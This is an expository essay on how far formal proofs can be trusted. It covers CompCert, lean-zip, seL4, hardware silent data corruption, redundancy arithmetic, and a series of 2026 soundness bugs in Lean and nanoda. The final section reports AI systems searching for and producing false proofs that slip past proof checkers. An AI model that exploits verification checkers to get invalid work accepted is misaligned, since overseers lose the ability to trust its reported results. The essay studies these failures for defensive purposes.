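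The running compiler also differs from the text that the theorem is about. Most of CompCert is written in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. A tool translates this code into another programming language, OCaml, and the finished compiler also includes some hand-written OCaml. Monniaux and Boulmé show how combining the two can go wrong. In Coq, a function always returns the same output for the same input, so one can prove that f(x) = f(x). But if a programmer connects f to an OCaml routine that returns a running count of its own calls, the two calls return different numbers, and the program reports that f(x) and f(x) are unequal even though they were proved equal in Coq.

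CompCert calls outside routines, for example to decide which values to keep in the processor's registers. The proof does not rely on these routines giving good answers, but it treats them as mathematical functions, which always return the same output for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé note that some of the routines are simple enough that people can confirm this by reading the code.

Testers compiled large numbers of randomly generated C programs with CompCert and found that its unproved front end mistranslated certain comparisons between numbers. They also found a fault in its model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model set no such limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction that does not exist on a real PowerPC. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected it. The proof about this step was valid, but the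 processor it described was slightly different from the real one.

After these reports, CompCert's main developer brought more of the front end inside the proof. The testers then used about six years of processor time testing the early 2011 version and found no wrong translations, though they found some in every other compiler they tested. Random tests cannot show that no errors remain, but the comparison with other compilers is strong evidence that the proof made a difference.

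CompCert has since reached the industry that Cohn worried about. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in a control system for nuclear plants. The engineers strictly avoid the CompCert extensions that its proof does not cover. They still need a linker, a separate program that joins the compiled pieces.

### Two bugs around a verified library

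The verified compression library from the first section, lean-zip, is a recent example of how uneven a proof's coverage can be within one program. Ten AI agents wrote it and its proofs. Its main theorem concerns a round trip: for all data d smaller than a gigabyte and every compression level n,

decompress(compress(d, n)) = d.

The round-trip theorem is exact but weak on its own, because it would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. Further proofs deal with the compression method itself. The theorem also does not cover files that did not come from the library's own compressor, such as damaged or malicious ones.

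*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that the AI agent testing the library received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it would not conclude there were no bugs to find. The agent ran 16 automated testing programs in parallel for about 19 hours to complete the 105 million runs mentioned earlier.

The runs exposed two bugs. One, the overflow in Lean's runtime described in the first section, can affect any Lean program that allocates an array of bytes, whatever its author has proved about it. The other was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the table of contents of a compressed archive. The parser accepted the sizes listed in a file without comparing them with the file's actual size. A tiny file that listed an enormous size could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash. Attackers can use such crashes to shut down a service,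 which is known as denial of service.

Nobody had proved anything about the parser. Including it in the proof would require specifying how it should treat false sizes, then doing the same kind of work already done for the rest of the library. The runtime would be harder to include because it is written in C++. A proof about it would need another layer that models either C++ or the compiled machine code.

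The absence of memory errors in the library's own code is limited evidence for the value of the theorems, because much of the credit belongs to Lean. Its checks exclude many such errors even in programs nobody has proved theorems about. The unproved parser had no memory errors of its own either, although it could exhaust the memory.

### Changing the machine to fit the model

Engineers can also change or restrict a system until the model fits it. The nuclear engineers who avoid CompCert's unproved extensions do this. Murray and van Oorschot call such changes side effects of a proof, and they doubt that all of them make systems more secure.

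seL4's theorem about information flow, for example, applies only if seL4 does not pass interrupts from devices on to programs. Programs that control devices must instead keep asking whether the device needs attention. Some users would accept a leak through interrupts and care only about keeping the contents of memory separate. A theorem for them might well be provable, but when Murray and van Oorschot wrote, nobody had proved it. These users had to give up interrupts or do without the guarantee.

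Murray and van Oorschot compare the changes and restrictions that a proof requires with those that stop real attacks. Ideally the two sets would be the same. Changes that only the proof requires can make a system slower or less convenient without making it more secure, and other changes stop attacks that the proof's model leaves out. A change made for the proof can even introduce a weakness. The seL4 team added a new scheduler so that they could prove that programs do not leak information through stored data, but this scheduler may allow leaks through timing. Murray and van Oorschot treat how much the two sets overlap as an open question.

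Sometimes the changes produce a proof about a system that nobody uses. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added an extra message to WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections, so that they could apply standard proof techniques. Their proof is about the modified protocol, and it does not show whether the extra message stops a real attack or only makes the analysis easier.

Murray and van Oorschot also ask what remains of a proof when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. Logically, a conditional guarantee establishes nothing about a system that violates its condition. But a large proof usually consists of many smaller results that don't all depend on every assumption, so a false assumption about interrupts need not undermine an argument about memory. Murray and van Oorschot do not expect a large verification effort to lose all its value when a single assumption fails, but they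 call the remaining value little understood and leave open whether anyone can measure it. Someone would have to go back through the proof to find out which results still hold.

### Whether the descent can end in physics

A lower layer can behave in ways that nobody thought to model. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a few lines of C that check that an array entry exists and then read it. Before 2018, one could have proved in a reasonable model that this code affects only certain parts of the processor's cache. The Spectre attack, published that year, exploits the way modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start executing them early. Even a wrong guess can leave traces elsewhere in the cache. One can add this behaviour to the model, but the next processor may have another feature that matters.

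If the proof extended down to the fundamental laws of physics, and physicists knew those laws completely, no deeper layer could cause surprises. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe hardware and software, argued in a 2024 online discussion that physicists do know them for everyday purposes. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll's claim that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Omohundro said this theory holds at energies below about 10^11 electronvolts, away from extremes such as black holes. By comparison, chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

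One critic doubted that the known laws are complete even in this range, and said that complete laws would not help much anyway. Physicists cannot derive the behaviour of ordinary materials from the fundamental laws alone. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, and rely on experiments to find ones that work. The critic argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure.

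Another participant agreed with Omohundro about the laws of physics, and expected that with unlimited computing power, a simulation based only on the Standard Model would give the correct freezing point of water. But the participant roughly estimated that real computers could handle only about two nuclear particles from first principles, while an oxygen nucleus contains 16. Physicists therefore have to approximate at each step from particles to nuclei, atoms and materials. They usually know what they are leaving out, but the errors can still be substantial. For decades, the main practical method for calculating a semiconductor's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, gave values that were too small. Transistors depend on this gap. This participant, too, was inclined to agree with the critic that formal verification could not be built on such derivations.

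Omohundro pointed out that people can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. His example was a weight on an ideal spring. If the weight has mass m and position x, measured from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, its motion obeys

m · d²x/dt² = −kx.

If v is the velocity, the total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². Its rate of change is v(m · dv/dt + kx), which is zero by the equation of motion, so E stays constant. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² cannot exceed E, and the weight is never further than √(2E/k) from its resting point at any time. A simulation could follow the motion only for a limited time.

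The proof is exact for the ideal spring, and part of it also holds for real ones. Friction only removes energy, so the weight still stays within the bound. But a push from outside adds energy, and a spring that weakens with age can stretch further than its original stiffness would allow. To apply the theorem to a real spring, someone has to measure k and find out how much k changes and what other forces act on the weight.

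The same problem would remain even if physicists had a complete theory and unlimited computing power. Physical laws determine what a given arrangement of matter will do, but nobody can work out from them how the atoms in a particular chip are arranged. Layer thickness and the positions of impurities vary from chip to chip, and people can learn them only by measurement, which is never perfectly precise or complete. Cohn had similarly argued about Viper that no description can capture an entire physical situation even at a single instant, let alone as it changes.

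Engineers therefore have to choose a level at which to stop, and the choice affects what they can prove. Another participant in the discussion mentioned the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Nobody could prove from basic physics that such a ship will keep its power, but the proof is trivial from a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail.

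Omohundro replied that people cannot prevent physical failures in general, but can put accurate bounds on their probability and limit the damage. He also said that engineers get their models from fundamental physics and experiments. The seL4 project takes a similar position, stating that proofs will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which people must validate by other means. For a processor, this includes running many chips at different temperatures and voltages and counting the errors.

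## Hardware faults and the theorems that allow for them

Data-centre operators have been counting such errors for years, and there are more of them than most software allows for. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports data from Google's machines that contradict two expectations it describes: programmers usually expect a chip to work correctly for its whole life, and large systems often rely on any error stopping the program at once.

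People can prove theorems about machines that sometimes make errors by including hardware errors in the model. This requires a fault model, which specifies which errors can occur, how often, and whether they occur independently. The theorem is useful only if its fault model fits the errors real hardware makes.

### Particles, defects and crowded memory

A memory cell holds a bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a tiny circuit. Fast particles, some from space and some from radioactive traces in the chip's packaging, can flip the bit. Engineers call this a single event upset. The cell is usually undamaged and works normally after the next write. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes such upsets as rare on the ground but notes that they could matter more if companies carry out proposals to put data centres in space.

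Other errors come from defects in the chip, which may be present from manufacture or appear after months of use. A processor contains several cores, each of which executes instructions, and a defective core may give wrong answers only for certain numbers, or only at certain temperatures and voltages. Unlike a cell hit by a particle, a defective core keeps producing errors until somebody removes it.

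Manufacturers pack the cells in memory chips so tightly that activity in one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Yoongu Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found errors from such disturbance in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. These errors violate the usual assumption that a memory cell changes only when it is written to.

Most servers protect their memory with an error-correcting code. A common one adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, chosen so that any two valid 72-bit words differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the damaged word is closer to the original than to any other valid word, so the memory can repair it. If two bits flip, the memory can detect that the word is invalid and report an error. Three flips can leave the word one bit away from a different valid word, and the memory then changes it to that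 word. The guarantee is therefore exact only for up to two flips per word.

The code protects only the data that the memory receives. If a defective core multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong product. Engineers use the term "silent data corruption" for a wrong result that raises no error signal.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigators' preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, the BEA, adds that the autopilot corrected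 the aircraft's path after four or five seconds, and that the drop probably happened during a switchover between flight-control computers.

Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In an alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the company blamed the combination of one type of elevator and aileron computer with version L104 of its software. (Elevators and ailerons are the movable surfaces that control an aircraft's pitch and roll.) European and American regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight with passengers. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets were affected. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026)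 that about 550 aircraft in the United States might need the change, at three hours' work each.

The worst case was much more serious than what happened to the JetBlue flight. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the European regulator's order of July 2026, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The order still describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". A working paper from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, explains that solar flares and cosmic radiation can cause a single event upset in this computer, but doesn't establish that one occurred on this flight. According to SIDC's *Single event upset*, a powerful solar eruption that autumn came on 11 November, almost two weeks after the flight, so it cannot have been the cause.

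Airlines could fix the problem by going back to an earlier version of the software, L103+. Two programs can behave identically on fault-free hardware but react very differently to a corrupted number. One might reject a reading that jumps implausibly, while the other acts on it. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents holds equally for both, so an engineer cannot use it to choose the safer one.

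### Error rates in data centres

Google and Meta both drew attention to defective processors in 2021. In *Cores that don't count*, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores for every several thousand machines. One of these cores made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and exactly reversed it when decrypting. Data encrypted and decrypted on that core came back intact, but data encrypted there and decrypted on any other core came out as gibberish. A round-trip test like the one lean-zip's main theorem describes would have passed on the defective core.

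Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a file decompression system that sometimes lost files because a processor had calculated the size of certain files as zero, so the software skipped them. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes how Meta's engineers traced the losses to a single core, which calculated 1.1^53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156 but got 1.1^52 right. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that silent data corruption affects about one in 1,000 of Meta's machines.

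Google's newer figures are similar. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data, with rates from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their tests miss some defective chips. If defects with other symptoms, such as crashes, are included, about 5,000 chips per million pass the manufacturers' tests and later prove defective, while the industry expects 500 or fewer.

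Finding these chips is hard. For one widely used type of server, tests run between installation and first use caught only 12% of the defective machines. Another 10% were found only through checks that programmers had built into critical services. Google sends a small selection of defective chips back to the manufacturers, who cannot reproduce the problem in 36% of cases. Longer tests at the factory would help, but manufacturers often consider it impractical to test each chip for more than a few minutes.

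Training a large AI system exposes the problem because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks, and a fault in one can affect the whole run. Most of these chips are GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's report on training its Llama 3 language model on 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

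*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a detector that ran during 35 million GPU-hours of production training and identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's figures give one per 3.5 million, which is fairly close given that the clusters and detection methods differ. Both rates exclude undetected corruption.

### From a rate to a probability

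Suppose that errors arrive at a constant average rate r and independently of each other. Divide a period of length t into n short slices. Each slice contains an error with probability of about rt/n, so the probability that none of them does is about (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

exp(−rt).

Meta's six interruptions in 54 days give a rate of one every nine days. The probability of a week without an interruption is then exp(−7/9), or about 46%, and the probability of 54 days without one is exp(−6), or about 0.25%. The formula follows exactly from its assumptions, but six events are too few to determine the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number in 54 days runs from 2.2 to 13.1, which puts the probability of an interruption-free week between 18% and 75%.

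Assuming independence is also a problem because a few bad chips make most of the errors. On AI chips already known to be defective, Mitra and colleagues measured a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, or about one every 45 days, which they note is far above the rate of errors from radiation. Suppose one chip in 1,000 is defective and errs at this rate, and the others never err. Over a year, nearly every defective chip will make at least one error, so about 0.1% of all chips will. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all the chips, exp(−rt) would imply that 0.8% of them make at least one.

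The average rate is the same in both cases. It predicts the total number of errors in a large cluster well, but it is misleading for a single chip, whose true rate is either zero or a thousand times the average. A chip that has made one error is therefore likely to make more.

### A memory error against a proved property

A proof can be a poor guide to a machine's behavior even when hardware faults are rare and most of them do no harm. Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel showed this for Java in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (2003). Java programs run inside another program, called a virtual machine, which first checks their types. Types distinguish a whole number, for example, from a reference to an object in memory. Researchers have proved for models of Java that a program that passes this check never treats a value of one type as a value of another. This property,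 called type safety, lets a virtual machine run a stranger's program in the same memory as trusted code.

The proofs assume that the memory does not change by itself. If a bit flips inside a reference, the reference may point to an object of the wrong type, and the type check's results no longer match what is in memory. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed the check and did nothing wrong while the memory worked. A single flipped bit in its data gave it about a 70% chance of taking control of the virtual machine.

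In an ordinary program many flipped bits have no effect, for instance because the program overwrites the damaged data before reading it. Here the attacker wrote the program and could arrange its data so that most flips were useful. An estimate based on ordinary programs would therefore have put the rate of harmful memory errors far too low. Govindavajhala and Appel pointed out that the same technique works against proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a formal proof that it is safe to run.

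One response is to prove a theorem that allows for the fault. Frances Perry and colleagues did this in *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (2007). In their language, a program does its calculations twice and compares the results before it sends out any data. They proved that if a program passes the type check and at most one fault occurs during the run, the program never sends out corrupted data without the hardware detecting it. The theorem contains no probabilities. It covers every time and place for the fault within the fault model, so it would hold even if an attacker chose them.

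### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

If three copies of a component do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority answer, the system can survive the failure of one copy. Suppose that each copy gives a wrong answer with probability p, that the copies fail independently, and that the voter is perfect. Exactly two copies fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the pair. All three fail with probability p³. The majority is wrong with probability

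3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001 this is 0.000002998, so the majority of three copies is wrong about 330 times less often than a single copy. If p is greater than 1/2, the majority is wrong more often.

The formula is exact when the answer is a single bit, because two wrong bits always agree. When the answer has more bits, the formula is an upper bound, since two copies can be wrong in different ways. *On Compositional Reasoning for Guaranteeing Probabilistic Properties* (Blech, 2012) describes a voter for three sensors that returns any value on which two of them agree, and the third sensor's value if all three differ. If only the first two sensors are wrong and they disagree, this voter still gives the right answer. Blech's framework has rules for proving upper bounds on the failure probability of systems like this one. In the voting example, the model draws a separate random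 error for each sensor, so the independence of the errors is built into the model and does not have to be proved with the rules.

Triple redundancy also works much better over short periods than over long ones. Suppose each copy breaks permanently at rate r and nobody repairs it. With three copies, the first failure comes after 1/(3r) on average. The voter then needs both remaining copies, and one of them fails after a further 1/(2r) on average. The system therefore lasts 5/(6r) on average, which is less than the 1/r that a single copy would last. Three copies are far more reliable than one during a flight of a few hours, but in a space probe that nobody can repair, the three-copy system may fail sooner than a single copy would.

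Real voters also fail. If the voter errs with probability 0.001, the system is about as unreliable as a single copy, however good the rest of it is. John von Neumann addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), which allows for every part to fail, including the voters.

Consider a voter that receives three bits, each wrong with probability η, independently. The majority of them is wrong with probability g = 3η² − 2η³. The voter itself reverses its output with probability ε. Its output is wrong if the majority was right and the voter reversed it, or if the majority was wrong and the voter did not. The probability of this is

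ε(1 − g) + (1 − ε)g = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The output then becomes an input to the next stage, where the same formula applies. With ε = 0.001, the probability of error settles at about 0.001003, however many stages follow. In a chain of 1,000 parts without voting, where each part reverses the bit with probability 0.001, the final bit is wrong with probability 0.43, so it carries almost no information. Voting stops errors from building up, but it does not bring the probability of error below ε, because the last voter can still fail.

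This works only if ε is less than 1/6. Above that value, the probability of error approaches 1/2, the same as a coin toss. Keeping the three inputs independent also takes many parts, because every voter needs three separate copies of everything that feeds into it, so the number of parts triples with each stage.

Von Neumann's more practical construction replaces each wire with a bundle of wires and treats the value carried by a large majority of them as the signal. After each operation, further components bring the wires closer to agreement. A few wrong wires don't change the signal, and the probability that a bundle gives the wrong signal falls very quickly as the bundle gets larger. This probability can be much lower than ε, provided that ε is small enough and the parts fail independently.

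### Proving how likely a program is to run correctly

Von Neumann's theorems are about circuits. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware*, by Michael Carbin, Sasa Misailovic and Martin Rinard (2013), applies similar reasoning to programs. It presents Rely, a language for hardware that saves energy by tolerating occasional errors. The programmer marks which operations may be unreliable, and a separate description of the hardware gives the probability that each one works.

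A specification in Rely might require a result to be correct with a probability of at least 0.99 · R(x, y), where R(x, y) is the probability that the inputs x and y are both correct when the calculation starts. A result counts as correct if it is the same as on faultless hardware. Because R(x, y) is a joint probability, the programmer does not have to assume that errors in x and y are independent.

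The program that returns the larger of two numbers shows how the analysis works. It reads x and y, compares them, and then reads one of them again to return it. Suppose that each of these four operations works with probability 1 − 10^−7, independently of the others. All four work with probability (1 − 10^−7)^4, so the result is correct with a probability of at least

(1 − 10^−7)^4 · R(x, y),

where the first factor is about 0.9999996. This is a lower bound because some errors are harmless. If x is 12 and y is 7, for example, misreading y as 6 during the comparison does not change the answer. Rely derives such bounds automatically by working backwards through the program and multiplying the probabilities.

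Loops are harder to analyze because, if an unreliable loop has no fixed limit on its repetitions, Rely has to allow for any number of them, and the product of the probabilities shrinks to zero. Later analyses can do better by accounting for how long a loop is likely to run. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs*, give the example of a random walk. A counter x starts at 1 and at each step goes up by one with probability 3/4 or down by one with probability 1/4, and the program stops when x reaches 100. The hardware fails at each step with probability p = 10^−7. The program could run for any number of steps, and the question is how likely it is to finish without a hardware failure.

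Their method looks for a function f(x) that never exceeds the probability of finishing correctly from position x. It is enough for f to satisfy two conditions, provided that the program eventually stops with probability 1. The value of f must always lie between 0 and 1, and while the program is running it must satisfy

f(x) ≤ (1 − p) · [¾ f(x + 1) + ¼ f(x − 1)].

The right-hand side is the average value of f after one more step, counting a hardware failure as zero. If f never exceeds this average, its value at the start cannot exceed its average value after any number of steps. Eventually almost every run has either failed, which counts as zero, or finished, which counts as at most one. The value at the start is therefore no greater than the probability of finishing correctly.

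Wang and colleagues try functions of the form f(x) = exp(ax + b). Dividing the condition by f(x) gives

(1 − p) · (¾e^a + ¼e^(−a)) ≥ 1.

An average of exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the average, a case of Jensen's inequality, so the expression in the second bracket is at least e^(a/2). The condition therefore holds if a/2 ≥ −ln(1 − p), which is about 10^−7. This allows a to be about 2 × 10^−7. To keep f(100) from exceeding 1, b must be at most −100a, or about −2 × 10^−5. At the starting position,

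f(1) = exp(a + b) ≈ exp(−1.98 × 10^−5) ≈ 0.99998.

The program therefore finishes without a hardware failure with probability at least about 0.99998. A quick calculation supports this. The counter has to gain 99 and gains half a unit per step on average, so the walk averages 198 steps, and 198 × 10^−7 is 1.98 × 10^−5. The advantage of the method is that a computer can find a and b automatically, even for programs whose average running time is harder to work out.

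This is an exact theorem about a probability. It applies without exception to every machine that fits the fault model, but the 10^−7 in that model is an input that the proof does not check. If the hardware actually failed 100 times as often, the same calculation would give a bound of only about 0.998. The program also has no way to repair a failure or carry on after one, so the theorem concerns only runs in which nothing goes wrong. (Rounding error is a different matter, because it follows fixed rules and is present even when the hardware works perfectly.)

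### Faults with a shared cause

Some of these theorems depend much more than others on the assumption that failures are independent. The assumption hardly matters, for example, for a 1,000-step program that runs correctly only if every step does, when each step fails with probability 10^−7. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is 0.000099995. If they are not, it is still at most 0.0001, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities.

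Independence matters a great deal for triple redundancy. Suppose that each copy fails with probability p and nothing more is known. The average number of failed copies is 3p, whether or not the failures are independent. The voter gives a wrong answer only if at least two copies have failed, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most half this average, or 3p/2. It reaches 3p/2 if copies fail only in pairs and each of the three possible pairs fails with probability p/2. Each copy then fails with probability p, so three copies are worse than one. The table gives the results for p = 0.001, with a perfect voter and single-bit answers.

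| What is known about the three copies | Probability that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | About 0.000003 |
| 1% of each copy's failures hit all three at once, and the rest are independent | About 0.000013 |
| Nothing beyond p | At most 0.0015 |

Even a small share of common failures removes most of the benefit of redundancy. Running the program three times on the same chip is the obvious way to save money, but it is also where common failures are most likely. If a particle flips a bit during one run, the other two will probably outvote it. But a core that always miscalculates 1.1^53 can give the same wrong answer three times, and the voter will accept it. Using three separate chips protects against this defect, but not against an error in their shared design, such as the one in the Pentium's division circuitry, or a bug in the program they all run. The same problem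 arises when a single flaw affects many decisions in a row.

Mitra and colleagues add that full duplication or triplication takes a great deal of energy, time and chip area on ordinary data-centre hardware. They also think techniques needing fewer resources are much less developed for defective chips than for radiation and ageing, which engineers have worked on for longer.

A fault model can be wrong about the form of errors as well as their frequency, for example if it makes the simplest assumption, that a fault flips one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Some results became zero, infinite, or the special value that computers use for "not a number". Among the results with flipped bits, only a minority had a single bit wrong. A theorem that covers only single flipped bits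 in a GPU's results would therefore miss most of these errors. Because the study simulated faults rather than observing them in use, it is better evidence about what a fault does than about how often faults happen.

Deliberate faults do not fit a probabilistic fault model. A failure rate of 10^−7 per step describes accidents, but an attacker who can cause faults does not choose steps at random and can try again after a failed attempt. Disturbance errors make this a practical concern, because software running on the computer can influence when they occur. Multiplying the small probabilities of separate faults is not justified when the same person may have caused them all, because the faults may not be independent.

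Theorems that assume a limit on the number of faults, rather than on their probability, still apply when faults are deliberate. A perfect voter gives the right answer whenever at most one of three copies is wrong, whatever caused the error. Perry and colleagues' theorem likewise covers a deliberate fault as long as there is only one. To use either theorem against an attacker, engineers need evidence that the attacker cannot cause a second fault. Counts of accidental errors cannot provide that evidence, so engineers have to examine who can reach the machine, what software it runs, and how its memory responds to attempts to disturb it.

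## How reliable proof checkers are

Even on faultless hardware, a proof guarantees nothing if it contains a mistake that the checker missed. Mistakes in proofs used to be mostly honest ones, but some proofs now come from AI systems that search for flaws in the checkers themselves. How far to trust a checker therefore depends partly on who wrote the proof.

### How much a kernel contains

The proof assistant HOL Light follows Milner's design, in which only the kernel can create theorems. Its kernel is unusually small, at about 400 lines of code according to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014). Apart from the rules for introducing new definitions, its logic has ten rules of inference and three axioms. The axioms are that an infinite collection of objects exists, that an element can be chosen from any nonempty collection, and that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.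 Hales saw good reasons to believe that the kernel has no bugs, partly because many specialists have read it.

In Lean, tactics, which are programs that search for proof steps, build a complete record of the argument called a proof term. According to Lean's documentation, the kernel only checks these proof terms. Other programs can check the same proof term later. But Lean's kernel does more than HOL Light's. For example, it has built-in rules for inductive types, which are definitions of structures such as lists and trees, while HOL Light derives these from its axioms, outside the kernel.

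Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that proof terms are a mistake because Milner's design already protects the kernel without them, they use a lot of memory, and the systems that store them seem to be the ones that put everything into the kernel. De Moura, Lean's creator, defends them in the postmortem on the Collatz bug because they allow the kernel to run in its own process, separate from untrusted code. In Milner's design, untrusted code and the kernel share a process, and the programming language has to keep them apart. Hales describes two ways in which OCaml, the language of HOL Light, failed to do this. One feature defeated its type system, and another let a program change what a theorem stated after the kernel had proved it.

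### What a proof of False makes possible

A soundness bug is a bug that lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof. People usually demonstrate one by proving False, a statement in proof assistants that should be impossible to prove.

If a checker accepts proofs of both a statement A and its negation, not-A, it can be used to prove any other statement B, such as "this program never crashes". A implies "A or B", and not-A rules out A, which leaves B. The argument is even shorter in arithmetic. If 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by a − b gives 0 = a − b for any numbers a and b, so all numbers are equal.

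A proof that never uses the bug is as valid as it was before, and people can find the affected proofs by running them all again through a repaired kernel. Brossard (2026) points out in a security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, that the bug could affect certified products. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation corresponds to its specification. If a manufacturer had used Lean for that proof, the evidence would be unreliable until somebody checked it again.

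### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found, with expert help, seven proofs of False in the proof assistant Rocq, but none in Lean's official kernel.

Lean had a good record until the summer of 2026. The Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July describe a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which is fairly easy because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers therefore recommend Comparator, which runs the untrusted file in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks that the proof establishes a statement from a separate, trusted file. Hulin's bug did not affect Comparator.

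Three days later Kumar published the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The Lean Language Reference confirms that the bug behind it worked even against Comparator. The proof also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

De Moura explains that the false proof passed both checkers because of two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check certain parts of some inductive types. Nanoda did check those parts, but it had a different bug. Kumar's proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in a place that Lean's kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, but the proof passed a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the false proof to the kernel, and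 Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean (2026) release notes of 10 August list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past Comparator when it was used without an outside checker such as nanoda. Nanoda caught all the new bugs.

It did not catch everything that followed. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, OpenAI's models produced another proof of False, which nanoda also accepted. In this case both kernels had made the same kind of mistake. The release repaired several other faults:

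- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found to be equal, and it combined these results in a way that made its answers depend on the order of earlier questions. An AI agent turned this into two different proofs of False. Nanoda caught both.
- On machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt data that the kernel was using. The bug in lean-zip's story was also in this runtime.
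- Older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, had bugs that could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

The last two show that a kernel's trusted base includes more than its source code. The Lean (2026) notes of 14 September add that the ways to prove False found by OpenAI's models all require a deliberately constructed input. These bugs matter only to people who check proofs from strangers.

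A proof checker can accept a false proof even when its kernel has no bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example from September. Lean allows users to settle a question by running compiled code and taking the answer as an axiom. When one text operation was given an extremely large position, its compiled code returned a whole sentence where its logical definition gave empty text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Anyone who had Lean list the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one, which shows that the proof relied on the compiler.

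De Moura wrote in a comment on the Collatz bug, quoted by Brossard, "This is going to keep happening." The number of reports does not show that Lean's kernel got worse during 2026, because people were also searching much harder. The Collatz bug affected every earlier version of Lean 4, so it was already there in March, when the search found nothing. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that a more capable searcher would also find nothing.

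### What a second checker adds

Running every proof through a second checker can stop a false proof, but there is little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. Paulson doubts that it helps and knows of no case in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days after he wrote this, de Moura reported that nanoda, an independent checker, had rejected the false proofs from OpenAI's first search. But the bugs behind them were not found through nanoda. Selsam was looking for them and already knew that the proofs were false.

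Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 10,000. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that both accept a given invalid proof is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. But some invalid proofs are harder to recognise than others, and this alone makes the figure wrong.

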